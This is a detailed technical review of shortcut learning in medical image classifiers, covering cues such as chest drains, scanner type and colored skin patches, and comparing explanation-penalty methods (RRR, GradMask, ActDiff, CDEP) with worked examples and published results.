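A shortcut works at a new hospital only if the model can recognize the cue there and the cue is still associated with the disease. DeGrave and colleagues showed that the first condition held for the patient's sex and for the projection, which is the direction the X-ray beam passed through the chest (front to back or back to front). Networks trained to detect these on one dataset could still detect them on the other.

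Projection doesn't meet the other condition in their data. Front-to-back images made up 58% of the Spanish collection that supplied the positives and under 5% of the collection that supplied the negatives. In the dataset built from journal figures and NIH images, they were less common among positives (26%) than negatives (40%). A classifier that treated a front-to-back image as a sign of COVID-19 would therefore have performed worse when moved from one dataset to the other. Patient positioning is a better example, since the average images from both datasets show similar differences between positives and negatives.

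DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, because about half was lost on the external test and some of the rest depended on positioning. The reasoning is plausible, but they did not measure how much depended on positioning, so "a minority" is an estimate.

A model that performs consistently across hospitals may still rely on shortcuts. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task Using Chest X-ray* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on internal test images and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three external collections. An internal AUC of 0.82 is far more believable than one of 0.99, and the steady external scores rule out heavy reliance on anything peculiar to one hospital, but not on a cue that all four sources share. In the Physics World interview, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital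 in a study contribute both positive and negative cases, which at least prevents a model from inferring the diagnosis from the hospital alone.

### Chest drains

Chest drains are a cue shared by nearly all hospitals, because doctors everywhere use them to treat large collapsed lungs. A drain appears only after someone has diagnosed the collapse, so a classifier that detects drains would be good at finding the patients who least need a diagnosis and might miss an untreated collapse in the emergency department.

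In *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (2020), radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared how well a network detected collapsed lung in patients with and without chest drains. The network, trained on the NIH collection, had an overall AUC of 0.87. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one.

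Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the comparison on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Two data science students with no experience of medical images labeled the drains in place of experts. Each test used 300 images with collapsed lungs and 300 without, and only the share of collapsed-lung images that showed drains changed between tests.

| Training images from CheXpert | CheXpert, all collapses with drains | CheXpert, none with drains | NIH, all with drains | NIH, none with drains |
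|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 8,000 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 16,000 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 24,000 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

More training data raised all the scores, but the networks still did better on patients with drains than on those without. With the largest training set, the gap was 0.08 on CheXpert and about 0.16 on the NIH images. One would expect this if the extra training images contained drains in the same proportions as the first ones. The networks had trained only on Stanford's images, so the gap on the external NIH images looks like the kind of shared shortcut that DeGrave and colleagues warned about.

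The gap doesn't prove that the networks relied on the drains. Doctors tend to insert drains for larger collapses, which are easier to see, so even a classifier that didn't use drains as a cue might do better on those patients. But a working drain also shrinks the collapse, which would make it harder to detect. None of the 300 comparison images contained a drain, so the tests don't show whether a drain beside a healthy lung would raise the score, a comparison that robust AUC includes.

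### Drains and scanners in MedCLIP

By 2026, many medical image models no longer learned from diagnosis labels alone. MedCLIP, for example, is a vision-language model that learned to relate radiographs to the text of medical reports. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) left the model's image network unchanged and attached 17 linear classifiers, called probes, at successive depths. They trained each probe to detect a disease from the information the network had extracted by that point.

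For collapsed lungs in the NIH collection, the last probe had an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. This gap of 0.028 is much smaller than the 0.17 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in the same collection, but it doesn't show that MedCLIP relies less on drains, because the tests aren't comparable. Nor are they comparable with those of Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues. In the MedCLIP test, the "with drains" group included 10,494 images that had a drain but no collapsed lung. When every image in a group has a drain, the drain can't help to rank them, so a model that relied heavily on drains might show no gap. Robust AUC would measure that reliance, but Pedersen and colleagues don't report it.

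They instead looked for signs of reliance in the probes' confidence, measured as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. Confidence stayed low for every group through the first 13 of the network's 16 blocks. After that, it rose most for images with a collapsed lung, and among images without one, it was higher for those with a drain. In earlier experiments with artificial cues, *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* had found that a small colored square affected a network's later layers, while noise spread over the whole image affected the early ones. The drain results fit that pattern, but real signs of a collapsed lung are also local and might emerge just as late. Distance from 0.5 also doesn't show whether a drain pushed the prediction toward disease or away from it.

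The drain labels are another weakness. People without medical training marked the drains in images of collapsed lungs, and a program trained on those marks labeled the remaining images. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found drains in three that the program had labeled as having none. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but the errors show that the labels need checking.

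Their scanner results seem to show more than they concluded. In a Spanish collection, 78 of the 82 test images with a collapsed lung came from Philips machines, which took only about half of the images overall. The last probe had an AUC of 0.801 on Philips images and 0.852 on those from the other manufacturer, but 0.875 on the two together. Zech and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled data from two hospitals. Predicting a collapsed lung from the manufacturer alone would give an AUC of about 0.73. The published counts also imply that the probe ranked Philips images of collapsed lungs above the other manufacturer's images without a collapse at least 94% of the time, compared with 80% when both images came from Philips machines.

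Some difference between the two groups of images was therefore helping the probe. It could be the scanner's noise, the letter R in a corner of the other manufacturer's images, or the patients, if one machine served a ward with sicker people. Pedersen and colleagues couldn't use their confidence curves to distinguish the effect of the noise from that of the letter. The 0.852 also means very little on its own, because the second manufacturer's images include only four collapsed lungs.

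### Magnetic field strength and orientation

Researchers can isolate a whole-image cue more cleanly if they control which images go into training. Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) did this in *SpurBreast*, using magnetic resonance (MRI) scans of more than 900 breast cancer patients from one university hospital. They cut each scan into slices and trained networks to detect which slices contained a tumor. In one version, all the training slices with tumors came from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and all those without came from 3-tesla scanners. In another, they turned images upside down so that orientation matched the label perfectly.

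| Cue paired with the label | Accuracy on held-back images with the same pairing | Accuracy on 150 patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 0.75–0.76 | 0.77–0.81 |
| Magnetic field strength | 0.99 | 0.52–0.55 |
| Vertical orientation | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The ranges cover two network designs. Won and colleagues repeated the field-strength and orientation experiments ten times with different patients. With the pairing, accuracy on held-back data reached about 100% within a few passes through the training data, while without it accuracy stayed around 50%.

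Won and colleagues also paired the label just as completely with the patient's ethnicity, menopausal status or type of surgery. Accuracy on the unpaired patients was then between 0.69 and 0.77, a much smaller loss. Evidently, a perfect correlation in the training data was not enough for a cue to dominate the network's predictions. The cue also had to be easy to detect from the pixels. Field strength was easy for the network to detect, but the researchers could see no difference between 1.5-tesla and 3-tesla images by eye, so someone checking the training images for suspicious objects would have found nothing to mark.

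Won and colleagues describe field strength as a global cue and orientation as a local one, because flipping an image moves its contents without changing the tissue's appearance. "Local" is misleading, since the flip moves nearly every pixel and there is no region that an annotator could outline as the distractor. The distinction does matter when annotators outline disease. Restricting a network to a tight outline around a tumor would hide most of the anatomy that shows which way up the breast is, so it might remove the orientation cue. Field strength affects the sharpness and noise of the tumor itself, so the network could still use it even if the outline were perfect.

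## How an explanation penalty changes training

When an audit finds a cue that occupies part of the image, such as a sticker or a pen mark, someone can annotate it on the training images. An explanation penalty makes the training loss depend on these annotations, which would otherwise have no effect. Four well-known penalties do this in different ways and don't all need the same annotations.

### One loss with two terms

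All four penalties fit the same template:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × explanation error

The prediction loss is usually the log-loss. The explanation error measures how far the network's attribution departs from the annotation, and λ (lambda) sets the balance between this error and the prediction loss. Rieger and colleagues point out that many attribution methods could be used to compute the explanation error, provided they are differentiable, meaning that it is possible to calculate how a small change in each of the network's weights would change the attribution.

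If λ is zero, the marks have no influence. If it is too large, the prediction loss hardly matters, and the network can minimize the total loss by giving every image the same score. Developers can't choose λ in the usual way, by trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on held-back images. In the imaginary archive with the stickers, the model that used the stickers did better on held-back images than the border rule, so this method would favor a λ of zero.

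Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, recommend raising λ until the two terms are about equal in size. In their tests, missing this balance by a factor of ten made little difference to accuracy. The resulting λ doesn't carry over from one network to another. Ross and colleagues used 1,000 in most of their experiments, while Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, searched between 0.0001 and 10 for the best λ for the same penalty.

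### A network with two pixels

The penalties are easier to compare on a network small enough to work out by hand. Suppose its inputs are two pixels, one from the lesion with a value of 1 and one from a colored patch with a value of 2. A single hidden unit multiplies each pixel by a weight of 1, adds the results, and adds a bias (a constant) of −2, which gives 1. It then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The output multiplies the result by 3, which gives 3.

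The final score, or *logit*, is therefore 3, which corresponds to a 95% probability of cancer. If the patch's value were 0, the hidden sum would be −1, the ReLU would turn it into 0, and the logit would be 0, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. The network relies on the patch, so a penalty should be greater than zero here.

### RRR and GradMask: penalties on gradients

RRR, the method that Ross and colleagues introduced, needs distractor marks. For each image, its explanation error is

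Σ_d [ m_d · ∂(log p₁ + log p₀)/∂x_d ]²

Here d runs over the pixels, x_d is the value of pixel d, and m_d is 1 if the network should ignore that pixel and 0 otherwise. The terms p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that the network assigns to disease and no disease, and ∂/∂x_d is the derivative, or gradient, with respect to pixel d. The full loss sums this over all images and adds a small penalty on large weights.

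With only two classes, the formula simplifies to (p₁ − p₀)² × Σ_d m_d (∂f/∂x_d)², where f is the score. In the two-pixel network, a small increase in either pixel raises the score by three times as much, so both gradients are 3. The two probabilities differ by 0.905, so the patch pixel adds 0.905² × 3², or about 7.4, to the penalty. The lesion pixel has the same gradient but adds nothing, because its m_d is 0. The method also has a gap. When the network gives an image a 50% chance of disease, p₁ − p₀ is 0, so the penalty is zero however strongly the patch influenced the score.

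Friedrich and colleagues give the same formula as Ross and colleagues. Viviano and colleagues print the square inside the derivative. This is probably a misprint, because the formula would then give a different quantity that could be negative.

Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients in the relevant region instead. They decided against it because the gradient at a relevant pixel should often be small when the network is already confident, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. They also chose a penalty over deleting the marked pixels because human marks may be imprecise. Images without marks can stay in the training set, where they contribute only to the prediction loss.

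The method worked very well on an artificial problem. Researchers added a gray square to a random corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade gave away the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 55% of the test images correctly. With the squares marked and the penalty applied, accuracy rose to 96%, the same as that kind of network achieved on digits without squares. But the researchers had added the squares themselves, so they could mark them perfectly. Marks on medical images are rarely that accurate.

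An explanation penalty can change what a network learns even when only a few images are marked. In another artificial problem, two rules separated the classes equally well, and an ordinary network always learned the same one. Marking the pixels that rule depended on in about 1,000 images, 5% of the training set, made the network learn the other rule instead. When every training step included some marked images, 50 were enough.

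Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, start from a disease mark instead, an outline of the lesion, and penalize the gradient everywhere outside it. The explanation error for each image is

‖ (∂ŷ₁/∂x) · (1 − x_seg) ‖₂

In this formula, ŷ₁ is the network's output for the diseased class, x is the whole image, and x_seg is a mask with ones inside the lesion and zeros elsewhere. The double bars with a subscript 2 mean the square root of the sum of squares. A second version, called "contrast," replaces ŷ₁ with the absolute difference between the outputs for the two classes. Simpson and colleagues reason that a pixel that raises both outputs equally doesn't affect the diagnosis. Their printed formula has no λ, but Viviano and colleagues add one.

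If the healthy class's output in the two-pixel network stays at 0, both versions give the patch a penalty of 3. This penalty is the product of the patch's weight (1) and the output weight (3), so training can reduce it by shrinking either. A small cut in the patch's weight lowers the penalty three times as much as the same cut in the output weight, and it reduces the lesion's influence on the score less.

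A network that no longer relies on the patch must still learn to recognize disease. With a patch weight of zero, the hidden sum is −1 and the score is 0, so the network can no longer detect this cancer. Training on the prediction loss has to correct this, for example by raising the bias from −2 to 0, which returns the score to 3, now entirely from the lesion. A penalty can only discourage one solution, and training can find another only if the remaining pixels contain enough information.

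Healthy scans contain no lesion to outline, so if developers apply GradMask's formula literally, the mask covers the entire image and any sensitivity to a healthy scan adds to the loss. Simpson and colleagues tested the contrast version of GradMask with training sets of 64 or 128 images. The average AUC rose by 0.007 to 0.027 on liver, pancreas and heart images and fell by 0.028 on brain tumors. They didn't remove or reverse a known cue in these tests, so the results don't show whether the penalty stopped the models from relying on a shortcut.

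### ActDiff: comparing two versions of the image

Viviano and colleagues proposed ActDiff, short for "activation difference," which doesn't use an attribution map at all. It also needs a disease mark. For every training image, a program makes a second version in which the pixels inside the outline stay in place and the pixels outside are shuffled at random. The network processes both versions, and the explanation error is

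‖ o_l(x_masked) − o_l(x) ‖₂

Here x is the original image, x_masked is the shuffled version, and o_l is the list of numbers that layer l calculates before applying its ReLU. If the background has no influence on that layer, both images produce the same list and the penalty is zero. Viviano and colleagues applied the penalty near the end of an 18-layer network.

Shuffling needs more than one background pixel, so suppose the two-pixel image also has some blank pixels that don't affect the hidden unit. If the shuffle swaps the patch with one of these, the hidden sum changes from 1 to −1, and the ActDiff penalty is 2.

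Viviano and colleagues shuffled the background instead of blacking it out because they didn't want to introduce a new artifact or change the range of brightness. But the shuffled background still contains the same colors in the same amounts. A network that responded only to how much purple surrounds a mole, regardless of where the purple is, might therefore receive a very small penalty for using pen marks.

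### Contextual decomposition, layer by layer

Rieger and colleagues applied contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP) to the colored patches in skin images. CDEP relies on *contextual decomposition*, which splits every number in the network into a part β (beta) that comes from a chosen group of pixels and a part γ (gamma) that comes from everything else. Researchers first developed contextual decomposition for networks that process text, and Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) extended it to image networks in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*.

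The calculation starts with two copies of the image. The β copy keeps the chosen pixels and sets the rest to zero, and the γ copy does the reverse. Both pass through the network together, and each layer has a rule for updating them.

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds a bias b. The weights can act on β and γ separately, but there is only one bias, so the rule divides it in proportion to the size of the two results:

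β′ = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

γ′ = Wγ + b · |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

A prime marks the value after the layer, and vertical bars mean the absolute value. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at many positions in the image, and the rule holds at each one.

A ReLU can't simply act on the two parts separately, because the results might not add up to the network's actual value. The rule applies it to β alone and assigns whatever is left to γ:

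β′ = ReLU(β)

γ′ = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β)

Some networks also have max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighboring values. For these layers, the method finds the position with the largest total β + γ and keeps both β and γ from that position.

Adding the two lines of either rule gives the ordinary layer's output. This holds at every layer, so the final β + γ equals the logit. Rieger and colleagues print the pair (β, γ) as equal to the logit, but they must mean the sum, as Singh and colleagues write it. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) gives the same bias and ReLU rules.

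In the two-pixel network, the chosen group is the patch, so β starts at 2 and γ at 1. The bias of −2 is split in the ratio 2 to 1, leaving β at 2 − 4/3 = 2/3 and γ at 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Both are positive, so the ReLU doesn't change them. Multiplying by the output weight of 3 gives β = 2 and γ = 1, which add up to the logit, 3.

The split between patch and lesion depends heavily on how the method divides the bias. The proportional rule gives the patch 2. If all of the bias went to γ, the patch would get 6 and the lesion −3. If all of it went to β, the patch would get 0 and the lesion 3. The network behaves the same way in all three cases. Singh and colleagues adopted the proportional rule, along with the present ReLU rule, after an earlier version performed poorly on deep image networks. That is a good practical reason for the rules, but it doesn't make 2 the only correct measure of the patch's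 contribution.

### CDEP and the meaning of zero importance

CDEP's explanation error for each image is

Σ_S ‖ β(x_S) − expl_S ‖₁

S is a group of pixels, β(x_S) is its contribution to the output for each class, and expl_S is the contribution the annotator wants it to have. The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute values. The method can use either kind of mark, because S can be a distractor with a target of zero or any other region with its own target. With a target of zero, the penalty for the patch in the two-pixel network is 2.

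The group S can also be a single pixel, which helps CDEP partly counter cues with no fixed location. Rieger and colleagues gave each handwritten digit its own color in training and reversed the colors in testing. They used CDEP to penalize the contributions of individual pixels, since one pixel can show color but not shape. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0% with CDEP but stayed at 0.2% with RRR. Guessing would give 10%, but 31% is still poor for a task that networks normally perform almost perfectly. Both methods succeeded on the easier problem with gray squares in the corners, where CDEP reached 97.2% and RRR reached 99.0%.

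The printed formula leaves out a step that the paper describes in words. Before comparing the contributions with their targets, Rieger and colleagues apply a *softmax*, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. A share can never be exactly zero, so the target of "zero importance" no longer means β = 0. The paper doesn't specify which numbers go into the softmax, and there are two plausible readings.

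Their notation suggests a softmax over β and γ within each class. The patch's share in the example is then e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73, so with a target of zero the penalty is also 0.73. A network that ignored the patch would still incur a penalty of 0.05 if the rest of the image contributed +3 to the output, and 0.95 if it contributed −3. Training could also lower the penalty by subtracting the same amount from the patch's β for both classes, which would leave the diagnosis unchanged.

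The stated purpose of converting the scores into probabilities suggests instead that the β values for the different classes are scaled together into shares that add up to 1. If the patch contributes 2 to the malignant output and 0 to the benign one, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12. A target of zero for both classes would be useless, because the penalty would be 1 whatever the network did. The sensible target would be an even split of 0.5 and 0.5, meaning that the patch favors neither diagnosis, and the penalty would then be 0.76.

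### Computing cost

Every training step changes the weights, so the training program must recalculate the explanation error each time. This rules out slow attribution methods. On a laptop, explaining one digit prediction took Ross and colleagues 1.54 seconds with LIME, the patch-hiding method, and 0.000045 seconds with gradients.

Penalizing a model's gradients takes more computation and memory than just calculating them. An ordinary training step has a forward pass, which computes the score, and a backward pass, which computes how each weight affects the loss. RRR and GradMask first need a backward pass to the pixels to get the gradients in the penalty. They then need a second backward pass, through both the forward pass and the first backward pass, to compute how each weight affects those gradients. This requires taking a gradient of a gradient, and the computer has to keep many intermediate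 values in memory until the second pass finishes.

Contextual decomposition avoids this because it computes β in a forward pass. Singh and colleagues describe the computation required as comparable to running the network once. CDEP therefore needs only the usual backward pass. ActDiff is similarly simple, since it runs the network on two images and compares the results.

Rieger and colleagues present CDEP's lower memory use as a major advantage, writing that the simplest gradient penalties more than double the memory needed, while CDEP adds only a small constant amount. Their own measurements on the digits with gray squares don't support this claim.

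| Training method | Seconds per pass through the training set | Peak memory, gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.7 | 0.027 |
| RRR | 11.2 | 0.046 |
| CDEP | 17.1 | 0.068 |

CDEP was slower than RRR and used more memory, but the network was tiny, and Rieger and colleagues expect the time and memory ratios to change with network size. CDEP's advantage should be clearest when developers adjust only the last few layers of a large, already trained network, because it then needs no gradients for the earlier layers, while RRR still has to compute gradients back to the input pixels.

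Their skin cancer experiment used this arrangement. Memory limits forced them to train RRR on 16 images at a time and prevented a wide search for its best settings, which matters when judging its poor performance there. CDEP's published code, *deep explanation penalization*, comes with a warning that the decomposition doesn't work on every type of network, so users may have to write some of the layer-by-layer code themselves.

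### Cues that cost nothing

Rieger and colleagues state that their approach assumes "a truthful explanation method." If the attribution misses a cue, the penalty has nothing to reduce. Small changes to the two-pixel network can make each kind of attribution fail. In every row below, the lesion pixel is 1, the patch is 2 and the score is 3. The CDEP column uses the printed formula, without the softmax.

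| Role of the patch | Score if the patch were blank | RRR | GradMask | ActDiff | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds to the lesion's signal (original network) | 0 | 7.4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Raises the score up to a ceiling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Suppresses the lesion's signal | 9 | 7.4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In the second row, two hidden units take only the patch as input. Their biases are 0 and −1, and their output weights are 3 and −3, so the score rises until the patch value reaches 1 and then stays at 3. At a patch value of 2, making the patch slightly brighter or darker doesn't change the score, so the gradient and both gradient penalties are zero even though the entire score comes from the patch.

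In the third row, one hidden unit has a weight of 3 on the lesion, −1 on the patch and no bias. The patch lowers the score from 9 to 3, but its β is −2 before the ReLU and 0 afterwards, so the CDEP penalty is zero. This resembles a patch that appears with benign moles and lowers the estimated risk of cancer. A real network usually has a second output for benign lesions, where the patch might have a positive β that CDEP could detect.

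ActDiff gives a nonzero penalty in all three rows because it changes the background and measures the effect. The penalty can also be too large, since it would apply to a hidden unit that responds to the patch even if the output gave that unit no weight.

An attribution method that works reasonably well on finished networks may become less reliable when training tries to lower the attribution, because any change that lowers it reduces the penalty, whether or not the network relies less on the cue. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, recommend testing explanations on simulated data with a known answer, or against new experiments. Viviano and colleagues tested medical imaging models and found no strong link between better attribution maps and better performance when the correlation between cue and label changed.

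Even a perfect attribution method would not stop a network from using a cue inside the permitted region, such as hair across an outlined mole or a ruler that nobody marked as a distractor. Penalizing one cue may also lead the network to another. Ross and colleagues used this effect deliberately, without annotations. They trained a network, penalized the pixels with the largest gradients, trained again, and repeated this to obtain several models that reached similar accuracy in different ways. On the digits with gray squares, the second model ignored the squares, but by the last round some networks had started using them again. They suggest having an expert inspect the models and choose the one that relies on the most appropriate features.

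## Colored patches in the ISIC archive

Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on the colored oval patches that lie beside about half of the benign lesions in the ISIC archive and none of the malignant ones. They used 21,654 images, 19,372 of benign lesions and 2,282 of malignant ones.

### What the patches are

Researchers don't agree on what the colored patches are. Rieger and colleagues have called them band-aids. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, call them color calibration charts, which photographers use as a reference for correcting colors. In a slightly different download of the archive, they counted patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images, or 46%.

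Neither name explains why the patches appear only with benign lesions. The images with patches may have come from a few clinics or studies that photographed only harmless moles. If so, they probably share other traits, such as the camera or the patients' ages, and a network could use those traits even if it ignored the patches.

A program, not a clinician, marked the patches for the CDEP experiment. It divided each image into segments of similar neighboring pixels, averaged the color of each segment, and marked the segments that differed substantially from a typical white person's skin tone. On darker skin, this rule might mark healthy skin as a patch. When Nauta and colleagues reused the resulting masks, they found that some didn't cover the whole patch, so they enlarged them all slightly. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can benefit from information about where a distractor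 is, rather than the value of medical expertise, since anyone can recognize a bright oval on skin.

### The CDEP experiment

Rieger and colleagues started with VGG16, a standard 16-layer image network already trained on everyday photographs. They froze its early layers and trained the rest to distinguish malignant from benign lesions. They compared ordinary training with RRR, CDEP and the simplest remedy, which was to discard every training image with a patch. They averaged the results over three runs.

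Singh and colleagues described the same experiment in their 2021 chapter, with different figures. Two of the chapter's three authors had also worked on CDEP. All the scores below are for test images without patches.

| Training method | AUC, Rieger and colleagues | AUC, Singh and colleagues | F1, Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Patch images discarded | 0.88 | not included | not included |
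| RRR | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of lesions flagged as malignant that are malignant. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of cancers found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of cancers missed. Benign lesions that the network classifies correctly don't enter the formula.

Nauta and colleagues note that Rieger and colleagues revised their results after publication. The revised F1 for ordinary training is 0.56 on the full test set, compared with 0.67 in the chapter. The chapter may have used the earlier figures, but it doesn't explain the difference.

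CDEP improved AUC by 0.02 over ordinary training in both sets of figures. That gain is small, given that the baseline differs by 0.06 between the two accounts. The test set used by Nauta and colleagues had 492 malignant images, so the standard error of a single AUC near 0.88 is about 0.01. Comparing two methods on the same images is somewhat more precise, so the gain could be real, but three runs are not enough to be confident.

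The advantage over discarding images was only 0.01. Discarding requires knowing which images contain a patch, but not where the patch is, and it needs no new loss function. It removed almost half of the benign training images, yet the network did slightly better without them.

RRR did much worse than no correction. Memory limits had restricted its tuning, so the result suggests that a poorly tuned penalty can do harm, but it is weak evidence that gradient penalties are worse than CDEP. Friedrich and colleagues also trained on ISIC images in batches of 16, and in their experiment RRR reduced accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, so small batches alone probably don't explain the failure.

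After correction with CDEP, the network's attribution maps gave little importance to the patches and barely changed for images without them. But the maps suggested that both the corrected and the uncorrected network were using rulers as a cue. Rieger and colleagues found some kind of measuring device in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones, in what they call a very rough count.

### The limits of a patch-free test

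A network could score well on patch-free images and still rely on patches enough to classify a melanoma as benign when a patch appears next to it. Testing on patch-free images wouldn't reveal this, just as testing at the clinic without stickers couldn't reveal the imaginary model's reliance on stickers.

Robust AUC would measure this reliance, but it requires malignant images with patches, and the archive has none. Rieger and colleagues did not create any for their tests, and they did not test the networks on images from other hospitals or clinics.

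The published AUCs give some indication of how the networks handled patched images. AUC on the full test set is a weighted average of the AUC for malignant lesions against benign ones with patches and the AUC for malignant lesions against benign ones without. In the chapter by Singh and colleagues, the RRR network has an AUC of 0.87 on all images and 0.76 on those without patches. If half of the benign images had patches, the network must have ranked malignant lesions above patched benign ones about 98% of the time.

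The network therefore did poorly on ordinary benign lesions but was almost perfect on those with patches. Either it still used the patches despite the penalty, or something else about those images made them easy to classify as benign. The same calculation gives about 99% for both CDEP and ordinary training, so we can't conclude from it that CDEP removed the reliance on patches either.

### Patches pasted beside cancers

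Nauta and colleagues made the missing test images by cutting patches out of benign images and pasting them into malignant ones. They removed by hand any image in which the patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of the 492 malignant test images. They trained a VGG16 network in the ordinary way, closely following the setup of Rieger and colleagues, and classified a lesion as malignant when the network's estimated probability of malignancy was above 0.4.

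The network found about 320 of these 361 cancers before the patches were added and only 69 afterwards. Its prediction changed from malignant to benign for 69.5% of the images. The paper describes this as a share of the cancers the network originally found, but the published sensitivities imply that it is a share of all 361. The network missed about 78% of the cancers it had originally found once a patch was beside them.

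They also ran the test in the opposite direction. A second network *inpainted* the patches in benign images, replacing them with artificial skin. The estimated probability of cancer rose for 99.7% of these images, and 21.1% of the predictions changed.

Pasting or inpainting can disturb an image in other ways, so Nauta and colleagues included two controls. When they inpainted random ovals in images that had never contained patches, sensitivity fell only from 90.2% to 87.0%. In the malignant images, inpainting the areas that the pasted patches had covered did not cause the large drops in probability, so the patches themselves were evidently responsible for those drops. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) similarly added pen marks to computer-generated skin images to confirm a suspected cue.

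To correct the network, Nauta and colleagues inpainted every patch in the training images and retrained it. This method uses distractor marks but needs no explanation penalty, so it works with any kind of classifier.

| Test images | Measure | Ordinary training | Trained on inpainted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, unaltered | Called malignant | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | Called malignant | 19.1% | 51.2% |
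| Benign, with original patch | Called benign | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign, patch inpainted | Called benign | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Benign, never had a patch | Called benign | 53.7% | 58.6% |

Retraining helped considerably, but a pasted patch still changed 33.5% of the predictions for malignant images, and the retrained network missed almost half of the cancers. Its training images contained no patches, so it couldn't have learned to associate patches with benign lesions. Nauta and colleagues suggest that its predictions were unreliable because the patches were unfamiliar. The network trained on images without dark corners may have failed for a similar reason.

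Discarding the patched images would also leave a network untrained on patches. This is the best argument for a penalty such as CDEP, which keeps the patches in the training images and discourages the network from using them. But Nauta and colleagues did not test a CDEP-trained network on images with pasted patches, so their experiment can't show whether CDEP would have done better than inpainting.

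The last two rows of the table support the idea that patched images differ from the rest in more than the patches. Even with the patches inpainted, the ordinary network correctly classified 78.8% of the benign lesions in these images, compared with 53.7% of the other benign lesions. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches may occur more often with lesions that are clearly benign. The patched images could also share a camera or a group of patients, and a network could use those traits even without the patches.

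Inpainting may also have introduced a new cue. All the inpainted training images were benign, so the network could learn to treat artificial skin as a sign of a benign lesion. Nauta and colleagues recognize this risk but see little evidence of it. Their random-oval control does provide some evidence, because the ovals reduced the retrained network's sensitivity from 86.8% to 79.3%, more than twice the drop for the ordinary network. They suggest inpainting random areas of other training images if the problem arises. If those included malignant images, artificial skin would no longer appear only in benign ones.

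### Six corrections compared

Friedrich and colleagues compared six corrections on the 2019 ISIC collection, again using VGG16 and patches as the known cue. Stored masks replaced the person in their feedback loop. They tested on images without patches and averaged the results over five runs.

Like RRR and CDEP, RRR-G and RBR penalize attribution to the patches, but they measure it differently. RRR-G uses Grad-CAM, a coarse attribution map calculated from a network's later layers, and RBR uses second derivatives, which require more computation. HINT instead rewards attribution to the relevant region. The last method, counterexamples, adds copies of the training images in which random values replace the patch.

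The table gives accuracy, followed by the percentage of the patch area that each type of attribution map highlighted.

| Correction | Accuracy, % | Pixel derivatives, % | Grad-CAM, % | LIME, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| RRR | 88.1 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| RRR-G | 88.4 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |
| RBR | 80.3 | 17.2 | 28.5 | 58.0 |
| CDEP | 87.9 | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 |
| HINT | 87.7 | 31.1 | 22.0 | 60.9 |
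| Counterexamples | 87.5 | 32.7 | 36.6 | 61.5 |

None of the corrections improved accuracy, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that all the methods improve both accuracy and explanations. Accuracy isn't very sensitive when most lesions are benign. In the collection used by Rieger and colleagues, calling every lesion benign would be 89% accurate. A small improvement in AUC like the one they reported could therefore have gone unnoticed here.

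Most of the map scores fell, which Friedrich and colleagues interpret as an improvement in the explanations. But the size of the change depends heavily on the type of map. RRR-G almost eliminated the patches from Grad-CAM maps, as it was trained to do, while LIME still highlighted about a third of the patch area. CDEP greatly reduced the Grad-CAM score but slightly increased the LIME score. The test set had no malignant lesions beside patches, so there was no way to check which map best reflected the network's behavior.

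After the researchers penalized the patches, RRR's maps highlighted another possible cue, dark corners, which the researchers had not identified as a problem in this dataset. The network may have switched to the corners or been using them all along. Friedrich and colleagues suspected further cues in the ISIC images and ran their remaining tests only on artificial problems.

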